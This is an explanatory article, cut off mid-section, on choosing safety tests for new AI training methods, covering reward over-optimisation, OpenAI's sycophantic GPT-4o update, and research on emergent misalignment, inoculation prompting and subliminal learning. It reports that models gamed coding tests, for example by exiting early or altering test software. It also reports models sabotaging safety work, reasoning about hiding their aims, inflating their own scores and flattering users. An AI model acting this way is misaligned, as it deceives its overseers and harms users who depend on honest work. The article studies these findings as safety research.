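# Testing new AI training methods without creating new hazards

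## What counts as a new training method and a new hazard

A training method is the combination of data, learning signal, architecture and environment that produces a model's behaviour. Developers often change this combination to make models more capable. Some changes have also led to unwanted behaviour that safety tests at the time did not cover, because they were written for earlier kinds of model. Developers therefore have to choose tests and safeguards for a new method before they know what behaviour it will produce.

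### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training changes the weights in many small steps.

Pretraining comes first. Developers cut an enormous collection of text into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In mathematical terms, the program lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training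 to Model Raising*, call the resulting model an extremely powerful auto-complete. It continues text fluently but does not dependably answer questions.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or a library of medical images.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the program shifts the weights towards answers that score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one a rater will pick. The predicted chance that a rater will pick answer A over answer B is commonly set to 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high r, so nobody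 has to read every answer.

Developers can grade a model's work more cheaply in mathematics and programming. In a typical coding run, the model writes a program to solve a problem, and separate software tests the program on prepared cases to compute the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. This has raised scores most on problems in mathematics, coding and science.

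An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. They can use these to restart after a hardware failure, return to a version from before a fault, or find when a behaviour first appeared.

### The four parts of a method

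Each of these procedures has four parts. The data are the examples and tasks the model trains on, and their order. The learning signal is the quantity that determines how the weights change, such as a prediction error, a rater's preference or a test result. The architecture is the structure of the network, including how information passes from one step of a computation to the next. The environment is whatever the model can observe and affect while it trains, which may be only the text or a computer with files and a network connection. A safety test on one model supports a conclusion about the next only if the assumptions behind the test still hold, and changing any of the four parts can make one of those assumptions false.

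Changing only the training data can be a large change. Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting all the pretraining data as the first-person experience of a single learner, ordered from simple to complex, which they hope would make values harder to separate from skills. They have not yet trained a model this way. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects in kitchens, compares three training regimes for the same robot model: broad pretraining, demonstrations of the target tasks, and both in sequence. The success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while safety violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The stable overall rate is reassuring, but the mix of violations changed, so a developer who checked only for the violations common under the old regime could have missed those that became common under the new one.

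The learning signal matters because training makes a model better at whatever earns the score. When human raters provide the score, a sensible test is to have people read the model's answers for bad advice or flattery. If a program provides the score, the model can also raise it by reward hacking, which means satisfying the program in ways the developers did not intend. Reading polished answers is a poor way to detect reward hacking.

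A change in architecture can make a test ineffective even if the data and reward stay the same. Some safety monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought. If a new architecture represents the intermediate steps as internal numbers rather than text, the monitor has little to read, and its good results on earlier models are no evidence about the new one.

What a model's output can do depends on its environment. *HazardArena* (2026) examines models that take in images and instructions and return movements for a robot. The vision-language models they were built on recognised many electrical, fire and privacy hazards when questioned, but the robot models did not reliably act on that knowledge. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning for movement suppresses or bypasses the relevant signals. Data and environment changed together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the failure.

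### Hazard, risk and novelty

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes the chain used in the machinery standard ISO 12100, which runs from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes close enough to touch the surface, and the harm is the burn. ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A hazard that could cause severe harm can therefore carry a small risk if a barrier makes that harm unlikely.

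There is less agreement on how bad an outcome must be to count as harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineering covers physical, environmental and increasingly some psychological harm, whereas some work on advanced AI considers only catastrophes, defined in one case as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The broader definition suits new training methods better because a minor failure in a small experiment may be the only early warning of a major one.

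A novel hazard is a source of harm that a new method creates or enlarges and that tests built for earlier methods were not designed to find. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, notes that a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that the developers fixed in advance. Adding more attackers, whether human or automated, will not reveal a harm missing from that list. Gaikwad found such harms in an openly available model by prompting it in languages other than English. Because this example concerns language rather than training, it illustrates the gap in testing but does not show that any new method caused one.

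Scale can make a known hazard much worse without making it novel. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm may be tiny for one interaction and large for a year of use. If each conversation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, a service with ten million conversations should expect about ten such cases, and the chance of having none is e^−10, or roughly 1 in 22,000. The European Food Safety Authority's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* makes the same distinction, counting as an emerging risk either a newly identified hazard or new or increased exposure to a known one. A known hazard at larger scale calls for running existing tests more often and tightening existing limits, while a novel hazard first requires a new test.

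### Three borderline cases

If a developer repeats last year's training with ten times the computing power, all four parts stay the same, so the method is not new, and most of the hazards will be familiar ones in a more capable model. The definitions fit less well when the larger run produces a source of harm that nobody has a test for. This can happen because of emergent capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues describe as arising unexpectedly during training and being hard to predict even with full information about the set-up. Precautions that apply only to new methods would miss that source of harm. Many developers' safety frameworks cover this case by tying safeguards to what a model can do, however it was trained.

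An old method in a new environment is a new method under the four-part definition, and *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it should be. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning on harmless coding problems and changed only the background text before each problem. One version mentioned that a file recorded the model's training performance and that poor results might lead the developers to abandon the model. In 36 scenarios with such background and no hint of a harmful act, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, produced harmful code at least once in 74.4% of training runs. For Qwen3-8B-thinking, a reasoning model, the figure was 5.8%. These figures do not estimate how often commercial training goes wrong, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to draw out such behaviour, counted a run even if the behaviour occurred only once, and used models of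 at most 14 billion weights. But a developer who examined only the coding problems and the reward would have seen nothing unusual.

Taken literally, the definition would make almost every run new, because developers change some file or prompt each time. A more workable rule is to treat a change as a new method when it removes an assumption that an earlier safety test depended on. However, developers can apply this rule only to assumptions they know they made.

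Whether tool use counts as a new training method depends on when the model gets the tool. If a developer trains a model in a familiar way and then connects it to a command line, the training method is old. The model could already write a mistaken command to delete files, but the connection creates the hazardous situation because the command can now run. If the model practises with the command line during training, the method is new, because the training environment has changed and the model can learn habits from the results of its own commands. Customers may see the same feature in both cases, and both need new tests, but only the second gives a reason to watch the training run itself.

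Judgements of this kind have started to carry regulatory consequences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may excuse a company from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A comparison based on tests that predate a change in training method can miss hazards the change introduced.

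### Approaches now under exploration

Researchers are exploring several methods that depart from the usual sequence, each for a definite advantage.

- Latent reasoning carries multi-step reasoning in the model's internal numbers, which could make hard problems faster and cheaper to solve than writing out every step.
- Continual learning after release keeps adjusting the weights while people use the model, so that it could acquire new facts and skills without another pretraining run.
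- Self-generated tasks let a model set problems for itself or for a copy, which would supply practice material after good human-written problems run out.
- Training many agents together could teach them to divide work and to coordinate, and gives each agent partners or opponents that improve along with it.
- Training on signals from a model's internals adds measurements of the network's activity to the learning signal, and might correct faults such as deception that do not show in the answers.
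- Training pipelines run by AI hand the choice of data, the writing of training code and the launching of runs to agents, which could speed up research and free scarce staff.

Developers already use a cautious method related to continual learning, called continual fine-tuning. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers update a released model in successive rounds, each of which produces a fixed version that they can test before anyone uses it. If a model changes during use, developers can't test each new version first.

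### Where the harm can occur

Harm can occur during training. This was a remote concern when models only predicted text, but it became practical when training runs began to execute code the model had written. Zhang and colleagues list possible harms, including falsified accuracy records, deleted checkpoints, exhausted memory and confidential files sent to an outside server. They also simulated three models training side by side, and some of the models inflated their own recorded scores or lowered a rival's.

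The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model before or without public release. This exposes fewer people than a public release, but staff may give the model access to source code and to the systems that train its successors. Outsiders see little of this use, and Bengio and colleagues single out internally used systems as a gap in public knowledge.

After release, harm can reach millions of users, and rare failures accumulate. Most published safety testing aims to prevent harm after release. A test of the finished model just before release may protect the public well, but it comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong during training or months of internal use.

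### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the damage was visible, too much else depended on the car. A training method follows a similar course. A team can easily drop it while it is an experiment on a small model, but later a company's products and hardware plans may depend on it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues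 call the policymaker's version of this problem the evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted several technical options kept open, to avoid reliance on any one. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that the cost is hardest to estimate early on, when Collingridge wants people to pay it. For example, nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes. The mistakes may also prove trivial, and an urgent goal can justify a less flexible choice.

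Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but engineers could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast the effects of the car in 1908. When developers know little about a technology, he recommends that they pursue varied designs, including some that are easy to correct. Few training methods are new in all four parts. If a method changes only the learning signal, its developers still have years of experience with the same data and architecture, and a fair idea of which old tests to distrust. If it changes all four parts, their position is much closer to that of someone forecasting the effects of the car in 1908.

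## Unexpected hazards from training on rewards

The score in reinforcement learning stands in for something the developer wants but can't measure directly. Early in training, the score and the quality of the answers usually improve together. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

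Answer length is a simple example. Raters tend to prefer longer answers because they often contain more information, so a reward model learns to score them highly. A language model trained on that score gives more informative answers at first, but later it makes them longer without adding information.

### The over-optimisation formulas

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the truth. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results against the gold score.

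They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the language model's weights never change.

To compare the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, then average over the answers the new model gives:

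KL = Σ p_new(answer) · log [p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)]

The KL divergence is zero if the models are identical. If every answer the new model gives is twice as likely as it used to be, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the true reward, counted from zero at the starting model:

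- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how much each step away from the starting model helps, and b is how fast that benefit declines.

For best-of-n sampling with the made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward is 0.75 at d = 1, rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and returns to zero, the starting model's level, at d = 4. Beyond that, the answers are worse than the starting model's. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers, and the return to zero to choosing the best of about 24 million, far more than anyone would sample in practice.

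Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because a developer can keep training. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In the second formula, the reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as large.

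The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Two things go wrong as d grows. First, some of the proxy's score is noise, so picking high-scoring answers partly means picking lucky ones. If the noise and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. True quality still rises in that case, but more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in true quality. Second, the model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model saw in training, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to this. For example, length may track quality among ordinary answers but stop doing so among very long ones.

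Proxy reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger language model scored better overall but went wrong at about the same distance from the starting model.

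The experiment leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A perfect model of those raters would also have rewarded this behavior. They also warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

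Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, but this does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

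How far can a developer safely go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting model can be at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't help anyone choose among the rest, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If K runs ahead of the data, the extra optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. Ten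 times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak reward closely followed the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Either way the returns are poor, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. They too used a model in place of human raters, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of running reinforcement learning.

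All these studies depend on a gold score, which a company training a product doesn't have. The company has to judge from its tests when higher reward has stopped meaning better quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could affect mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

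OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It has not published a comparison with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

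Before release, the model went through several kinds of check:

- Offline tests, run on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release looked mostly at direct harm by malicious users. An assistant that agreed too readily with a well-meaning user fell outside them.
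- In a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers who spent time talking to the model did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between good results from a user trial and the unease of a few expert testers, and it went with the trial results. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were the same kind of data as the new reward signal, and the other measures also reflect what users like in the moment. A model trained to please users should do well on a test of whether users are pleased, so the good results were weak evidence that the training had not gone too far. The expert testers were the only check with some independence from the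 reward, but OpenAI gave their doubts the least weight.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because OpenAI still had the old weights and controlled every copy in use. But it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

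Much of this could have been foreseen. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But it had not yet turned any of that work into a release test. The size of the effect was harder to predict because it came from a combination of changes that each looked harmless. Still, a developer could have tested for sycophancy before release without predicting the size of the effect, and anyone adding a reward for user approval had an obvious reason to do so.

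OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's coding environments

A model can cheat a program that checks its code. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they used programming tasks from its real training runs.

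The researchers began with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat. In one version of the experiment, they continued its training on synthetic documents that resembled ordinary web text and described the hacks. In another, they put hints in the system prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to these hacks. For example, a model could end the program with a success code before any test ran, return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever it is compared with, or alter the testing software to report every test as passed.

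The model learned to cheat, as expected. Unexpectedly, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, starting at about the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers gave it an ordinary-looking job on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, for instance by building a deliberately weak detector of reward hacking. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors. Nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause it.

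Next, the researchers applied ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model mainly in conversation would have concluded that the training had fixed it. Adding more varied situations to the safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacking in the first place.

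*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern after a different kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. Ordinary safety training may therefore teach a model where to behave well without removing what it learned earlier. Such training is probably still worth doing because it makes the bad behaviour less common.

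The most important limit of the Anthropic study is that the researchers supplied the exploits and chose tasks where they would work. In a normal run, a model has to find an exploit itself, and developers have a chance to notice and fix the task. Supplying the exploits made the experiment practical but may have changed the result, because documents that present several tricks together as "reward hacking" could teach a model to see them as one kind of conduct with a bad reputation. The study therefore shows that real training tasks can produce this outcome, but not how often normal training does. Because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

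Researchers have tried to reproduce, in open models, the finding that learning to reward hack can make a model more broadly misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases, so that an honest solution would fail and a hack would pass. The system prompt described the hacks. They then tested the trained models on invented dilemmas, including one in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

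Other attempts have had different results. Some open models learned to hack reliably but misbehaved only occasionally elsewhere. In experiments where models found the hacks themselves, without documents or hints, they hacked often, sometimes in new settings, but showed almost no wider misalignment. This is the strongest reason to doubt that reward hacking always leads to wider misalignment, and it suggests that the Anthropic researchers' shortcut of giving models information about the hacks may have affected their results. It doesn't settle the matter, because those experiments also used other models and a different range of tasks.

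Reward hacking itself was certainly foreseeable. Gao and colleagues could already cite collections of examples in 2022, and a careful engineer could find a bug that lets a coding task accept an early exit as success. The spread from cheating on tests to sabotage was much less obvious. Earlier in 2025, researchers had seen something similar after fine-tuning on insecure code, so by the time of the study developers had reason to check for it in reinforcement learning. Before that, a developer would have expected a model trained on exploitable tasks to write bad code, and would have tested its code.

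### Inoculation prompting

Developers can close loopholes in the training tasks, but they can't be sure of finding them all. They could also penalise a model for planning a hack in its chain of thought, though that risks teaching it to leave the plan out. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead told the model during training that hacking was allowed.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the general technique. The developer changes the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves that request out when people use the model. For example, if the training examples contain code that passes only the supplied tests, the prompt asks for that kind of code. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly produced the behaviour before training worked best, so developers can compare candidate prompts without training a model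 with each one.

In the Anthropic study, a single line permitting reward hacking cut the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. The usual explanation is that pretraining has taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, so training that rewards forbidden cheating strengthens the bad character too. With permission, passing the tests by a trick counts as following instructions, so the model has less bad behaviour to generalise from.

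Jose and Stastny got a similar result. Their inoculated models learned to hack but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. But they note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it used. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the technique in its production training.

Inoculating a model with a prompt works only if the developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. The model passed the usual tests, speaking well of reward hacking and keeping to that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models with no inoculation. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on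 the combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A developer who checked the inoculation by asking the model its opinion of reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that it had worked. The experiment covers one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might work better.

There is some evidence that it might. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also placed the inoculation before the harmful training, in this case fine-tuning on risky advice. In one version, the misalignment rate fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions close to the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on others. Inoculation prompting did better on the close questions and about equally well on the others. The improvement is large, but a model that misbehaves in 17% of cases is still not fit for release.

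*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that using the inoculation phrase or a close paraphrase after training can bring the misaligned behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could do the same. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers run reinforcement learning. An inoculated model therefore needs testing with prompts that resemble its training prompts as well as with ordinary ones.

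Inoculation also does not stop the hacking, and may speed it up. A model that has practised faking test results is of little use to a customer who wants working software, even if the model is otherwise aligned. The technique depends on developers knowing which behaviour to permit. A prompt that permits passing the tests by any means may cover exploits that nobody has found yet, but it would not cover other unwanted behaviour that a new reward happened to encourage. Developers cannot write a prompt permitting that behaviour until they have noticed it.

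## Unexpected hazards from training data and self-generated tasks

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model harmful even though, unlike reinforcement learning, it has no reward to game. The model only learns to imitate examples, which a developer can read beforehand, but experiments since 2025 have produced harmful behaviour from examples that showed little sign of it.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

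Emergent misalignment got its name from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model about other subjects, and some of its answers resembled nothing in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, recounts that these answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity.

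The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had picked those questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate is a better guide to how the model behaves in general, although it would still be far too high for a product.

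Betley and colleagues also trained models on two sets of control data. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither set produced broad misalignment. So the flawed code did not cause the misalignment by itself. It also mattered that the assistant in the original examples slipped flaws into code for users who had not asked for them. Inoculation prompting makes use of the same difference between requested and unrequested behavior.

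### Replications

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it did not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect on average than obviously wrong ones.

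Open models have been less consistent, at least with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. The models had between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They repeated each run with a different random seed and counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure version. Two models met that standard both times, both with more than 200 billion weights. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the secure version of one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure version described confronting the person with a gun.

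Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from these runs and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment kept 93% of the coding skill on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But a developer can find the stopping point only by testing for misalignment during training. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that point came after 8 of 40 steps. Stopping early may also hide the problem in some models, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly on adversarial prompts as the fully trained version.

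Bad advice seems to trigger misalignment more strongly than insecure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport.

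Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the harmful answers must have caused it, not fine-tuning in general. But they trained each model only once on each dataset. They also warn against comparing misalignment rates across studies, because the rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

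### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reviewers can see that insecure code is insecure, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything else and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on the remaining lists. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student too.

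The effect occurs only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the answers also destroys it. The lists therefore do not contain a coded message about cats that any model could read.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing this with the teacher's own change gives

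Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and points partly towards that change whenever the student's and teacher's outputs differ. This is true whatever inputs the student trains on, including random numbers.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero, and its output is a + b. The trait depends only on b, and the teacher's training raises b to 1, so the teacher's output is 1. A student trained to produce that output raises both weights equally and ends with a = b = 0.5. It has picked up half the trait, although the output never showed b separately. In a model with different starting weights, the output might instead be a − b. That student would lower b to match the teacher's output, which would move it away from the trait.

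*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one step near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes thousands of steps. Cloud and colleagues tested a longer run on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the teacher as having some extra outputs that nobody trained. The student learned to match only those outputs, using images of random noise, and never saw a digit or a label. In a reproduction, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's steps were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the alignment was positive on 78% of them.

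The effect is fragile in language models. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One Qwen model named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer from full fine-tuning in three open models.

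However, the digit experiment shows that LoRA is not always necessary for the effect. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service changes the weights. For now, developers who use LoRA to train a model on the output of another version of the same model have the most reason to test for the effect.

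### Tasks a model sets itself

Some methods let the model choose its own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write puzzles about short programs and then solve them. In some puzzles, the model had to work out a program's output from its code and input. In others, it had to find a suitable input or write the program itself. Separate software ran the programs to check the answers.

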